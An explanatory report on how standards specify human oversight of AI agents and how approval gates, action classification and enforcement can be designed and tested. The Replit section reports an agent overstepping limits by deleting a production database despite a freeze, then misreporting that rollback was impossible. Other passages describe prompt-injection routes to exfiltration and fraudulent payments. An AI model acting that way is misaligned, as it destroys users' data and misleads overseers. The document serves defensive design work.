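# Human Oversight of AI Agents: How Standards Specify It and How It Can Be Tested

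## What is human oversight of an AI agent, and what does a standard specify?

Human oversight of an AI agent is the arrangements through which people approve, stop or correct what the agent does. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out actions through software tools. It may pay an invoice, change a customer's record or run code, and it often takes many such steps without a person choosing each one. The oversight mechanism consists of the rules, the software, the screens that show requests to reviewers, and the reviewers themselves. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) notes that lawmakers treat such mechanisms as a central safeguard for high-risk systems, most prominently in Article 14 of the EU AI Act.

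Reviewing an agent's finished work is a poor substitute for overseeing it while it runs. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewers of outputs miss many errors and that some wrong actions are damaging or irreversible. Testing before release is not enough either, because developers build agents to work without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list every possible sequence of actions in advance. However, *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that oversight during the run can be expensive and can reduce the autonomy that made firms want an agent.

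In an invented example, a company runs a purchasing agent that takes 1,000 actions a day. In 900 of them, it reads something, such as an invoice or a price list. In 60, it drafts an order or a message without sending it. Another 20 update supplier records, including 5 that change the bank details the company uses to pay a supplier. The last 20 are payments, 5 of which exceed a limit the company has set. The 5 changes of bank details and the 5 payments over the limit are the consequential actions, because a mistake in one of them can permanently send money to the wrong place.

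The figure of ten in a thousand is made up, but it is close to a real measurement. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed 998,481 tool requests from its customers' agents and classed 0.8% of the actions as irreversible. However, Anthropic's own model, Claude, did the classifying. Nearly half of the requests also came from software engineering, so the share in a purchasing department could be quite different.

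### The path of one tool call

Suppose the purchasing agent finds an invoice above the limit and proposes to pay it. The model inside the agent cannot access the company's bank account directly. Before any money moves, the model produces a tool call, which is a request to an outside program that specifies the invoice, the amount, and the account to pay.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open specification for connecting models to outside tools. MCP's *Tools* (2026) describes a client, which is software on the agent's side, and a server, which offers the tools. The client requests a list of tools from the server, the model selects one, and the client sends the call. The server carries out the call, and the result goes back to the model, which uses it to plan its next step.

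The client is part of the harness, the ordinary software around the model that passes on its tool calls and can block them. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes the harness as the runtime environment that gives an agent its constraints, feedback loops and control points. The harness should contain an enforcement point, where code allows or blocks an action.

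Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is a working example. Its harness runs each call through a fixed series of checks, described in Anthropic's developer documentation. It first runs checks that the developer has written, then applies rules that deny a call, rules that force a question, the session's general permission mode, and rules that allow a call. The last step is a function through which the developer's own program can ask a person to decide. A call approved at an earlier step never reaches this function, so human approval placed there covers only the calls that earlier steps left undecided. Developers who run the agent unattended can choose a mode that refuses most calls that would otherwise prompt a question. Such a gate fails closed, meaning that it blocks the action when the approver is unavailable.

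The model does not do this enforcement. Anthropic explains that instructions in a prompt shape what Claude tries to do but don't change what Claude Code allows. The company in the example could tell its agent never to pay above the limit without asking, and the agent might nearly always comply, but that instruction is not an enforcement point.

The server can act as a second enforcement point. MCP requires servers to implement access controls, so the payment system can refuse a request that the harness let through. In the version released on 28 July (Model Context Protocol, 2026), a server may also respond to a call by asking for confirmation, and the client then repeats the call with the user's reply attached. Supabase, a database company, plans to use this to check with the user before running a query that would delete data.

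Once the server has acted and the bank has moved the money, the harness can no longer block the payment, though it can still block the agent's next action. A person can intervene when setting the agent's limits, while the call waits at the harness or the server, while the agent works, or after the payment. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) lists more points for intervention, from setting the goal to investigating an incident, and notes that each comes with different information, delay and workload. A reviewer at the harness may see only an account number, while the payment system may also hold the supplier's history and a record that the number changed yesterday.

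### Approval, monitoring and review

"Human in the loop" is the usual phrase for all of this, but it does not distinguish between kinds of oversight. Anthropic found that 73% of the tool calls in its sample appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, but this figure does not separate people who approved a call from those who could only have interrupted it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes three roles: a person is in the loop when approving each decision, on the loop when monitoring and intervening in exceptions, and over the loop when setting objectives and reviewing overall performance. For a single action, these roles differ mostly in timing.

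Approval before the action requires an approval gate, a step at which the action must wait for a human decision. In *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), the system pauses the action, shows the reviewer the context, records the decision and resumes according to the reviewer's input. Only this form of oversight requires a human decision before the action takes effect. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* describes asking after an irreversible action as "notification rather than control". *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) proposes that the harness hold back only the steps that depend on the waiting action, so the purchasing agent could go on reading invoices while a large payment waits. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that approving every step becomes impossible as chains of actions grow longer, and recommends human decisions at defined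 points, chosen by the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of the action.

Under monitoring with the power to stop, a person watches the agent run and can interrupt it. People seem to move towards this approach with practice. In Anthropic's data, newer users of Claude Code let it run with no manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as active monitoring and argues that effective oversight means being in a position to intervene when it matters. The figures do not show how many harmful actions the interruptions prevented, and the most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Anthropic's argument is plausible for code, where a bad edit can usually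 be undone, but a payment may take effect before the watcher has finished reading about it. *Regulating AI Agents* raises a similar doubt about emergency stops and rollbacks, which may be of no use against consequential, irreversible actions. The watcher also needs a signal that separates bad actions from unusual ones, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes. A payment to an honest supplier that has changed banks, for example, would look unusual.

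Review after the action depends on a good record of what the agent did. It suits the 900 reads and the 60 drafts, and it lets the company correct its rules for the following day. It works for a change of bank details only if staff notice the change before the next payment goes out. Until then they can quickly restore the old account number, but restoring it after the payment does not recover the money. A reviewer who looks at actions one at a time can therefore misjudge whether one is reversible, because that depends partly on the actions that follow.

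Some writers also count setting limits beforehand as oversight. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* takes up a proposal by Baum and Laux under which people exercise influence in advance, through constraints and authorisation boundaries. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), an exploratory study of developers who use software agents, found them already doing this. They configured settings and boundaries before delegating a task and drafted plans jointly with the agent, as well as monitoring it and reviewing its output. Course slides from UT Austin distinguish what the agent can touch from when it must ask. A boundary determines what the agent can touch, and should hold even when the agent is wrong about what it is doing. But a limit set in advance still needs an enforcement point, because without one it is only an instruction to the model.

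### Requirements, recommendations and drafts

The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission define a standard as a document that a recognised body approves by consensus and that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. The definition comes from their drafting rules, ISO/IEC (2021), and slides from the Japanese standards bodies, JISC/JSA (2026), still refer to that edition. A standard is binding only when a law or contract refers to it.

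In a standard, the verb shows whether a provision is binding. "Shall" marks a requirement, which under the ISO/IEC rules states objectively verifiable criteria and permits no deviation by anyone who claims conformance. "Should" marks a recommendation, a course of action the committee considers particularly suitable without excluding others. Miesner and Mattiuzzo (2015), in *KANBrief 2/15*, urged committees to decide clearly whether a requirement is necessary and, if it is not, to consider leaving it out. Software specifications often use capital letters to show which words have this special force. In the guidelines of OASIS, a consortium that publishes such specifications, "must" binds anyone who claims to conform only when it is written in capitals, and otherwise has its ordinary English meaning.

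Under MCP, a human SHOULD always be able to deny tool calls, and clients SHOULD ask for confirmation of sensitive operations, but servers MUST implement access controls. A purchasing agent could therefore conform to the protocol even if nobody could refuse its payments, although its makers would have disregarded a recommendation.

Drafters also choose whether to prescribe a product's design or its performance. In the ISO/IEC rules' example of a table, a design requirement specifies four wooden legs, while a performance requirement sets criteria for stability and strength and leaves the legs to the manufacturer. Committees are to prefer performance requirements wherever possible. For the purchasing agent, a design clause might read, "The product shall display a confirmation window before any payment above the limit." A performance clause might read, "No payment above the limit shall take effect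 without a recorded decision by an authorised person." An assessor can check for the window in a minute, but a product could display it and send the payment anyway. The performance clause rules that product out, but the assessor must then look for every route by which a payment can take effect. ISO/IEC acknowledge that performance requirements can lead to complicated, costly and lengthy testing.

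The same rules bar phrases such as "sufficiently strong", because nobody can verify them objectively. "Meaningful human oversight" has the same weakness unless the text specifies what a tester would measure. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* suggests measuring whether people detect errors, how well they intervene, how long it takes, how heavy the mental load is and how the system recovers. A conformance test, meaning a repeatable test of whether a product does what a specification requires, needs criteria like these.

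A document's status matters as much as whether it uses "shall" or "should". An ISO committee draft is still under consideration by the technical committee. According to an update from ISO, a later draft needs approval from at least 75% of the member bodies that vote, and the final draft must pass another vote on the same terms. A "shall" in a committee draft may therefore become a "should" or be removed before publication. ISO and IEC also publish technical reports, which may contain no requirements. Government guidance is another kind of document, such as Singapore's framework for agentic AI, which recommends that organisations define the checkpoints at which human approval is required, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports.

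### Three design failures

Oversight of an agent can include rules, screens and reviewers and still let a consequential action through without a real decision to allow it. Three design defects cause this. This three-way division is analytical, and no standards body appears to have published it in this form.

A company may classify actions without enforcing anything, so that the software marks a payment as high-risk but the payment still goes out. It may enforce rules without classifying actions, so that the same gate stops both a price lookup and a change of bank details. Or it may build a bypassable approval, a gate that leaves another route to the same effect. For example, according to University of Vermont guidance on Claude Code, the agent's file tools and command line both reach the same files, and a control on one does not automatically cover the other. The usual remedy is complete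 mediation, the security principle that every action passes a check.

Classification, enforcement and unavoidable approval are separate properties, as four versions of the purchasing agent show.

| Design | Tells the 10 apart? | Blocks until a decision? | Covers every route? | What happens to the 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk labels only | Yes | No | No | They take effect, with a label in the log |
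| One gate for all 1,000 actions | No | Yes | Yes | They wait in a queue with 990 others |
| Gate for the 10, on one route of two | Yes | On that route | No | They wait only if the agent happens to use that route |
| Gate for the 10, on every route | Yes | Yes | Yes | They wait for a decision while the other 990 proceed |

Evidence that a design has one of these properties does not show that it has the others. For example, if a clause requires a company only to sort its agent's actions by risk, the design that only labels actions would satisfy it, and so would the design that holds all ten payments and account changes for a decision.

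## What goes wrong when actions are classified but nothing is enforced?

Action classification means sorting proposed actions by features such as possible harm and reversibility. Companies have good reason to do this before building an approval gate, because they need to know which actions should go through it. Problems arise when they classify the actions but never build the gate.

### How actions are classified

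Most schemes weigh reversibility heavily. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which proposes limits on how far developers should automate an action, calls reversibility the most important criterion because it "converts an error into a cost".

A reversible action may still do serious damage before someone undoes it. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) therefore classifies actions by both their reversibility and how much damage they do if they are wrong. According to the paper, coarse categories block safe actions, while very fine ones make the classifier hard to maintain.

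Who is affected matters too. The severity scale in *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) separates effects on the user's own files from effects that reach another party, an outside address or shared data, and accounts for whether the action gives someone else lasting access. Data sensitivity covers cases that reversibility misses, such as reading a payroll file, which leaves nothing to undo. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) scores data sensitivity separately from reversibility, on a range from public information to regulated data.

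Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort tool calls into five classes by reversibility and suggest a treatment for each. Their classes and treatments appear below, with examples from the invented purchasing company.

| Class | When it applies | Treatment | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Act | Reading a price list |
| R1, restorable | The earlier state is on record, the agent can write it back without help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change | Act, then notify | Editing a draft order |
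| R2, compensable | A known further step leads to an acceptable equivalent at a limited cost | Ask, or act within a pre-approved budget | Opening a supplier record that staff can close but not erase |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort; changes to access also belong here | Ask every time | Giving a user permission to approve payments |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall or make up for the effect | Never act autonomously, though a person may authorise the action | Sending one supplier's confidential prices to another |

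A call's most serious effect determines its class, and a call the classifier does not recognise counts as R4. The same tool can fall into different classes depending on its parameters.

The company can undo a change to a supplier's bank details only until the next payment, but the change counts as R1 if the classifier considers only the supplier's record. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft, has a similar weakness in its scheme for financial firms. It lists twelve classes of action, and marks moving funds as irreversible and updates to customer records as reversible. A change to a supplier's bank details would look like a record update, although it determines where the funds go. The company should classify the change by the payments that will follow it.

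A "reversible" label can also be wrong about what can be recovered. Waghmare and Sufi tested what happened when a colleague edited a file after the agent did. Restoring the saved copy removed the agent's edit but also erased the colleague's work in all eight cases. They also closed and reopened browser tabs containing unsaved text. Text in an ordinary text box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, so any single label for "close tab" would be wrong in at least one browser. People who read the same description may also disagree about the label. A co-author who reviewed 148 draft labels with AI help agreed with only 75.

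Risk can also depend on what the agent did earlier. The Model Context Protocol's maintainers note that a tool that searches emails becomes more dangerous if the agent can also send data out (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Waghmare and Sufi's software can raise the class of a sending action once the agent has read data. They replayed recorded agent runs, including 29 in which they could link a successful attack to a particular action. Their software would have asked for approval of that action in all 29 runs, compared with 18 for a simple rule that separated reading from writing. However, all 11 extra cases depended on treating web pages the agent had visited as a possible way for data to leak. The replay also did not test whether a person would have refused approval.

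### Where the label goes

*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes whether an action can be undone from whether a person must approve it. The first depends on the action and the cost of rollback, and the second depends on how the developers designed the system. An R4 label describes whether an action can be undone, but it has no effect on approval until some software acts on it.

Many companies will first put the label in a policy document, which staff can read but the payment system does not check. Hsu and colleagues describe a policy that gives an agent read-only access while the agent's credential lets it write. In that case, the credential determines what the agent can do. For platforms on which staff build many agents, they want prohibited actions to be "unavailable in software rather than prohibited by policy".

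The company may instead put the label in the agent's prompt, for example by writing that changes to bank details are high-risk and need permission. Like a payment limit in a prompt, this is an instruction that the model may not follow, while an enforced rule would block a forbidden call whatever led the model to make it. The difference matters most when the agent reads hostile text because, as the protocol's maintainers point out, models cannot reliably distinguish a user's instructions from those an attacker has put in an email.

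A label in a log comes too late to stop anything if the harness records the action and passes it on without waiting.

Labels can also come from the server that provides a tool. MCP lets a server give hints about each tool, such as whether it only reads and whether its changes are destructive. A client may use these hints to decide when to ask for confirmation. However, a server can give false hints, so clients must not trust hints from untrusted servers. MCP's maintainers write that the hints "aren't enforcement" and recommend network controls or sandboxing where a company needs a guarantee. Even accurate hints may be too crude. Waghmare and Sufi converted the hints for 481 tools into their own classes and compared the results with their draft labels. For 61 tools, the two differed on whether the agent would have to ask. Using the hints instead of the labels would have removed the question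 for 20 of these tools and added it for 41, although the draft labels have not been proven correct either.

A risk label can stop an action only if a system enforces it. *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sorts agent actions into three tiers. The agent carries out low-risk, reversible actions alone, informs an operator while carrying out medium-risk ones, and waits for approval before taking high-risk or irreversible ones. AWS tells customers to write these tiers as rules in the gateway that the agent's calls pass through, rather than rely on reference documents alone. The guidance promotes AWS's own products, but the principle does not depend on them.

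Waghmare and Sufi likewise keep the classifier separate from the gate. The classifier returns a class for each call, and the gate prompts for approval of R2, R3 and R4 calls. The gate makes no decision on R0 and R1 calls, which leaves the client's existing permissions in force. A company that installed only the classifier would at best get accurate labels, without any new approval prompts.

### A high-risk change that goes through

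Suppose the purchasing company receives an email that appears to come from a supplier and gives a new bank account number. The agent reads the email and proposes a tool call to replace the number in the supplier's record. The classifier labels the call "high risk" because it changes bank details.

The harness writes the call and its label to the log. No code in the harness uses the label, so the harness passes the call on like any other. The payment system then checks whether the agent's credential allows it to update supplier records. It does, because the agent makes 20 such updates a day, so the payment system changes the account number.

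Two days later, the agent pays the supplier's next invoice. The amount is below the company's limit, so the payment isn't labeled high-risk, and the money goes to the new account. When the real supplier asks why it hasn't been paid, an auditor quickly finds the account change in the log, correctly labeled.

The classifier was right, so a more accurate one would not have helped. The company needed a rule in the harness or the payment system that held any change of bank details until an authorised person approved or rejected it. The rule should also hold any action left without a label because the classifier crashed.

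### The Replit incident

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's coding agent, which creates software from plain-language requests. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database despite an instruction declaring a "code and action freeze", wiping out data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

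According to heise's *Artificial intelligence*, the freeze was written as an instruction to the agent in the file replit.md. The agent was to make no changes without explicit permission and to show every proposed change first. SaaStr, in its own account, counts eleven further warnings in capital letters. Replit's software did not enforce the instruction or the warnings by blocking changes. The AI Incident Database's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025), which reproduces a report by The Register, quotes Lemkin as concluding that there was "no way to enforce a code freeze" in such products. He added that the agent broke another freeze seconds after he posted this.

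Replit was using the same database for preview, testing and production, heise reports, and SaaStr says the agent had direct access to it. A command issued during development could therefore delete live data. Recovery was the technical safeguard that worked. Lemkin restored the data with a rollback, even though the agent had told him this was impossible.

Much of the detail comes from Lemkin and from the agent's messages. The agent's statement that it had "panicked" is weak evidence of what caused the deletion, especially since it was also wrong about the rollback. But Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data and wrote that this "should never be possible".

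A freeze is a much cruder classification than R0 to R4, since it puts every change into one class that needs permission. It has the same defect, though, because the agent still had the access to carry out actions that Lemkin had made clear were off limits.

Masad announced better rollback, a mode for planning without changing code, and automatic separation of the development and production databases. Tom's Hardware quotes him saying the separation was meant "to prevent this categorically". According to Replit's current documentation, the agent reads the production database through a read-only copy and cannot modify it. Changes to the structure of the development database can still reach production when the user publishes the app. Replit flags those that could remove data and applies the changes only after the user approves them.

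The new restriction applies whichever command the agent chooses and does not depend on the agent obeying a warning. It protects only the production database that Replit manages, so it is narrower than a freeze on all changes. The agent can still edit the development database, and SaaStr doubted that the planning mode would enforce a code freeze.

### When classification is enough

There is still a good case for classification alone. Hsu and colleagues propose a first level of assurance in which software compiles an agent's permitted actions and controls from the firm's documents and settings, without running the agent. They intend this to be cheap enough for a firm to list every agent it has. That matters at the scale they describe. The bank BNY reports that 20,000 employees are building agents on its platform, and it would be hard to design and test gates for all those agents at once. The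 list can also reveal conflicts, such as a read-only policy paired with a credential that can write. At this level, however, the firm can claim only what it believes it has deployed.

Labels also let an auditor find ten consequential actions among a day's thousand without reading the rest. They help identify where gates would be worth adding. The purchasing company's labels show that only 5 of its 20 daily updates to supplier records change bank details, so a gate on those would require 5 decisions a day instead of 20.

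For some actions, the company needs only a label in the log. Reading a public price list, for example, requires no approval. A label may also be enough for an agent that can read only non-sensitive data and whose credential prevents it from changing anything, because the credential already enforces that limit.

Restorable actions (R1) need slightly more, because Waghmare and Sufi have the agent act first and then notify someone. Someone has to receive the notification and be able to reverse the change before its effects spread. Checking an edit to a draft order can wait until the next morning. A change of bank details needs a gate unless the company can be sure that someone will check it before the next payment.

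## What goes wrong when rules are enforced without classifying actions?

A company can make the opposite mistake and enforce rules on every tool its agent uses without asking which actions are dangerous. Each rule then applies to everything its tool can do. Microsoft's *Define risk-based autonomy and action boundaries*, a training unit for developers, warns that treating all actions alike can either slow work down or create needless exposure. The purchasing company could have either problem, depending on how strict its rules are.

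### Rules set per tool

Claude Code's deny, ask and allow rules can each cover a whole tool. When a deny rule covers a whole tool, Claude Code hides that tool from the model.

Anthropic's Claude Code applies deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, however specific each rule is. A company that denies the payment tool therefore can't use an allow rule to permit small payments. Docker's *Permissions* describes a different order for Docker's agents, with allow rules before ask rules. If an ask rule and an allow rule both match a call, Claude Code prompts the user, while Docker's software runs the call. A company that moved its rules from Claude Code to Docker could lose an approval step without noticing.

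Within one product, though, per-tool rules are dependable, because ordinary code compares each tool call with the rule. AWS places this check in a gateway outside the agent's code, so it works the same way however developers built the agent.

The same tool can be used for both harmless and dangerous actions. Suppose the purchasing agent uses one tool to update supplier records, both to correct a phone number and to replace a bank account number. A rule that refers only to the tool must allow both changes, require human approval for both, or deny both.

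### What the extra questions cost

Suppose a reviewer spends 30 seconds on each request. The table shows how much review time the company would need under different rules on a day with 1,000 actions, including 20 updates to supplier records and 20 payments.

| Rule | Requests | Review time | Consequential actions left unreviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about everything | 1,000 | 8.3 hours | 0 |
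| Ask about all updates and payments | 40 | 20 minutes | 0 |
| Ask about payments, allow updates | 20 | 10 minutes | 5 |
| Allow all updates and payments | 0 | None | 10 |
| Ask about changes of bank details and payments over the limit | 10 | 5 minutes | 0 |

Asking a person to review every action would take a full working day, and 99 of every 100 requests would be routine. Per-tool rules can reduce the time to 20 minutes, but reducing it further with such rules leaves some of the ten consequential actions unreviewed. The result in the last row requires a rule that distinguishes between uses of the same tool.

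For one agent, 20 minutes of review a day may be reasonable if it keeps the rule simple. With 100 such agents, the company would need about 33 hours of review a day, compared with 8.3 hours if it reviewed only consequential actions. Under the simple rule, three in four requests would also be routine, which could make reviewers less attentive. Some decisions need more than 30 seconds. A reviewer may have to phone a supplier to confirm a new bank account, and the 15 minutes saved on routine requests would leave more time for that call.

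### Rules that look inside the call

The company can get closer to the last row with rules that check a call's parameters. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example rule that lets a user named John process refunds below $500. The same kind of rule could enforce the company's payment limit. The refund rule already involves some classification, since whoever wrote it decided to treat large refunds differently from small ones.

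Claude Code's own rules are more limited. They can compare a parameter with an exact value or a text pattern, but they cannot test whether a number is above a limit. For tools from MCP servers, only deny rules can match a parameter, so the company could not use a rule to request approval for new bank details. It would have to write its own check.

Another option is to split the tool into one for contact details and one for bank details. A plain ask rule on the second tool would then catch all five changes of bank details. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a Google paper on enforcing rules for agents, also favours narrow tools. A tool that sends money takes a recipient and an amount, which are easy to check against a rule. A tool that runs any program the agent writes is much harder to constrain, because enforcing a rule would require working out what the program does.

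### When each step is permitted

Even a rule that checks every parameter can miss harm that comes from a combination of actions. The purchasing agent is allowed to read a supplier's confidential prices, which it needs to compare offers, and to email other suppliers. If it emails those prices to a competing supplier, it discloses a secret through two permitted steps. Paying the same invoice twice is a simpler case, since each payment looks correct on its own.

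The programmer Simon Willison calls one such combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker who controls text that the agent reads can then trick the agent into sending out private data. The Model Context Protocol maintainers say users routinely combine tools from several servers, which makes such combinations easy to assemble. They suggest that a client could treat a session as tainted once the agent has read untrusted data, and require more approvals from then on.

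The rules in AWS's system cannot catch the two-step disclosure by themselves, because they receive only the current call's input as context. A rule that catches it needs a record of what the agent did earlier. Enforcing such a rule also requires that the record be trustworthy (*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, 2026).

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, give the idea a formal definition. They define a policy as a function that the software evaluates before each action:

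π(A, P, s, Σ) → a number from 0 to 1

Here A is the agent's identity and registered details, P is the path of steps it has completed, s is the action it proposes, with its input, and Σ is a record shared across all the organisation's agents. The function returns the probability that the action would violate the policy. It must be deterministic so that an auditor who supplies the same inputs gets the same result.

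In this scheme, a per-tool rule is a special case that ignores the path, the input and the shared record. It returns 0 if the type of action is on the agent's list and 1 if it is not. AWS's refund rule also uses the input, so it falls between a per-tool rule and the full function.

Kaptein and colleagues' policy against data leaks depends on the agent's path. When the agent proposes to send something outside the organisation, the policy takes the highest sensitivity level of the data the agent has accessed and divides it by the maximum possible level. If the purchasing agent has read a price list rated 3 out of 4 and then proposes an external email, the policy returns 0.75. If the agent proposed another read instead, the policy would return 0.

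The software combines the results of several policies into one score:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ)

Suppose a second policy, which grows stricter as a run gets longer, returns 0.2 for the same email. The combined score is 1 − 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.8. The organisation sets the scores at which the software allows an action, pauses it (for example, to ask a person) or blocks it. Blocking everything would prevent all violations but also all useful work. Kaptein and colleagues therefore want organisations to maximise the value of completed tasks while keeping expected violations within a set limit.

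The formula gives the chance of at least one violation only if violations of different policies are independent, which they would not be when two policies respond to the same sensitive email. The inputs are also weaker than the notation suggests. Kaptein and colleagues present no experimental results, and Kyvvu, the company all three are affiliated with, treats the scores in its own product as indications of severity. Turning these scores into real probabilities would require many recorded runs in which people had marked the violations, which the paper says do not yet exist at the scale needed. One of the paper's example policies is also too permissive. It lets a high-risk agent take an external action if any human approval appears earlier in the path, so approval of one email would also cover the next.

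The paper makes a sound case that some rules need history, since a rule that checks only the email cannot take the price list into account. It offers no evidence that the scores would be accurate or that the thresholds would work well.

### Tests of rules that use history

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests simpler rules of this kind. Its system checks each proposed call against earlier calls and the current state of the company's records. One rule requires a refund to go to the original payment method or a gift card. In simulated customer service for a shop and an airline, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the rules 77.4% of the time without the system, and GPT-5 followed them 83.7% of the time. With the system, both followed the rules 100% of the time and completed slightly more tasks.

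The system stops any call that breaks a written rule, so the 100% is less surprising than it looks, and it does not show that the written rules covered every harmful action. The results without this protection are more informative. In them, Sonnet 4.5 tried to send a refund to the wrong account, although its instructions forbade this.

Tiffany and colleagues compared history-aware policies with lists of permitted tools. Before the agent starts, a language model reads the user's request and writes a policy for that task. If the user asks the agent to pay an invoice from Acme, for example, the policy makes it read the invoice list first, pay only Acme, and pay the amount on the invoice. The researchers assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent and checked whether any sequence of permitted calls would achieve the attacker's goal.

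On short tasks, the tool lists ruled out 83–87% of attacks, depending on the model, and the history-aware policies ruled out 93–95%. The gap was much wider on long tasks, where the figures with Gemini 3.8 Flash were 32.4% and 64.6%. The researchers wrote the long-task attacks themselves and aimed them at tools the task needed, where a tool list is weakest. The result therefore shows how much a tool list can miss in that situation, but not how often it arises. Most attacks that still succeeded depended on the meaning of text, such as a false statement in a report, which fixed code cannot judge.

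The history-aware policies were also slower. A long task took 679 seconds on average, compared with 577 with a tool list, mainly because writing the policy took longer. Some policies were wrong, and one blocked legitimate work because it expected the name "London Luxury Hotel" when the database contained "London Luxury". On the short tasks, agents with these policies completed 1 to 5 fewer of the 97 tasks than agents with no policy.

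Each of these policies covers a single task. In the earlier example of the fraudulent email, the agent changed a supplier's bank details and paid the supplier two days later, probably as part of another task. A rule could catch that payment only if it could check when the bank details last changed, using either the payment system's records or a shared record like the one Kaptein and colleagues propose.

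History also does not determine whether a person should approve an action. Tiffany and colleagues' software returns a blocked call to the agent without asking a person. They say the need for human confirmation depends on whether the action is irreversible and how much risk the user accepts, and they leave that decision to a separate policy.

### How much assurance an action needs

*Pre-Action Risk-Graded Assurance for Agent Interactions* (Zagarella, 2026) proposes a way to express that decision. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that one person submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. The draft has no formal standing as a standard and expires on 25 February 2027. Its file name uses the term "autonomy governor".

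Zagarella argues that deciding only whether to permit or block an action leaves out how much assurance the action needs before it goes ahead. In his scheme, the software uses a risk signal for the proposed action to set a required level of assurance, and lets the action proceed only once that level is met. It also records the risk, the requirement and the outcome. For an agent's tasks, the levels range from acting alone, to drafting for a person to confirm, to waiting for a person's authorisation. Another scale covers how thoroughly the person must prove their identity.

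The draft differs less from existing products than Zagarella suggests, since Claude Code and Docker already have "ask" as a third outcome. But "ask" does not specify who must answer or how sure the system must be of their identity. Under the draft, a clerk could confirm an ordinary order, while a change of bank details might require a finance manager to log in again.

The draft does not define how to calculate risk or convert it into a level. It offers an optional design in which the required level rises as soon as a check on the agent's work fails and falls again only after a sustained run of good results. However, one passage requires the level to rise after a single failure, which conflicts with another that leaves the level unchanged as long as the pass rate stays above a lower threshold. An agent that failed one check in 20 could fall under either rule.

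### The case for simple rules

A defender of fixed rules could reply that grading actions by risk adds places for error. An assessor can test the rule "no change of bank details without approval" by attempting such changes and seeing whether any go through. If the software uses a risk score, the assessor must also examine how it calculates the score, where the thresholds are and what happens when several policies interact.

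Fixed rules also leave less to misjudge while the agent is running. Zagarella himself warns that an attacker who can influence the risk signal can lower the required assurance without triggering a refusal. A rule that puts every change of bank details on hold has no such signal to manipulate.

However, whoever writes a fixed rule still has to judge which actions are safe. If the company allows its whole update tool, it has judged all 20 daily updates to be safe, and it will be wrong about five of them every day. Strict lists can instead block actions the agent needs. In one of Tiffany and colleagues' tests, the list excluded the email tool as too risky, so the agent could not send a reply that its task required.

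The reply is a strong argument against risk scores calculated during the run, but a much weaker one against classifying actions beforehand, because the company can classify them once and write the result as fixed rules. Rules that use history can also be simple. Kaptein and colleagues expect most policies to be yes-or-no checks, such as whether an approval has occurred.

Three such rules would help the purchasing company a lot. The software would hold every change of bank details, every payment over the limit, and the first payment to any account that has changed. There are five changes a day, so the last rule would add at most about five requests, and the reviewer would spend about seven and a half minutes a day on 15 requests. Graded assurance would be worth the extra complexity if the company wanted different people to handle different approvals, or stronger proof of identity for some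 of them.

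## What stops an approval step from being bypassed?

A rule that holds every change of bank details for approval protects the purchasing company only if the agent cannot make the change another way. Computer scientists were working on the same problem more than fifty years ago, when organisations wanted to share one computer among users who were not all allowed to see the same data.

### The reference monitor

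*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) advised the US Air Force on how to stop users who have a legitimate account and can run any program from getting data they are not cleared to see. A barrier around the computer does not stop these users, because they are already inside it. Anderson therefore recommends a reference monitor. Every time a program tries to use a file, a device or another program, the monitor checks the attempt against a list of what the program's user may do.

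The checking mechanism must be tamper-proof, the system must always invoke it, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. If someone can alter the mechanism, its checks cannot be trusted. If some programs run without the checks, those programs become part of the security mechanism and must also be tamper-proof and small. If nobody can establish that the mechanism works in every case, there is no basis for certifying the system as secure.

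Anderson describes how the HIS 635, a commercial computer of the time, failed these requirements. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But to read input or write output, the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with that check switched off. Treating the operating system as part of the checking mechanism would not have helped, because it and its supporting software contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to analyse completely.

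Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) sets out the principle of complete mediation, which requires a check on every access to every object. The principle applies during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation. The paper also warns against reusing an earlier check's result to save time, because the user's authority may have changed since then.

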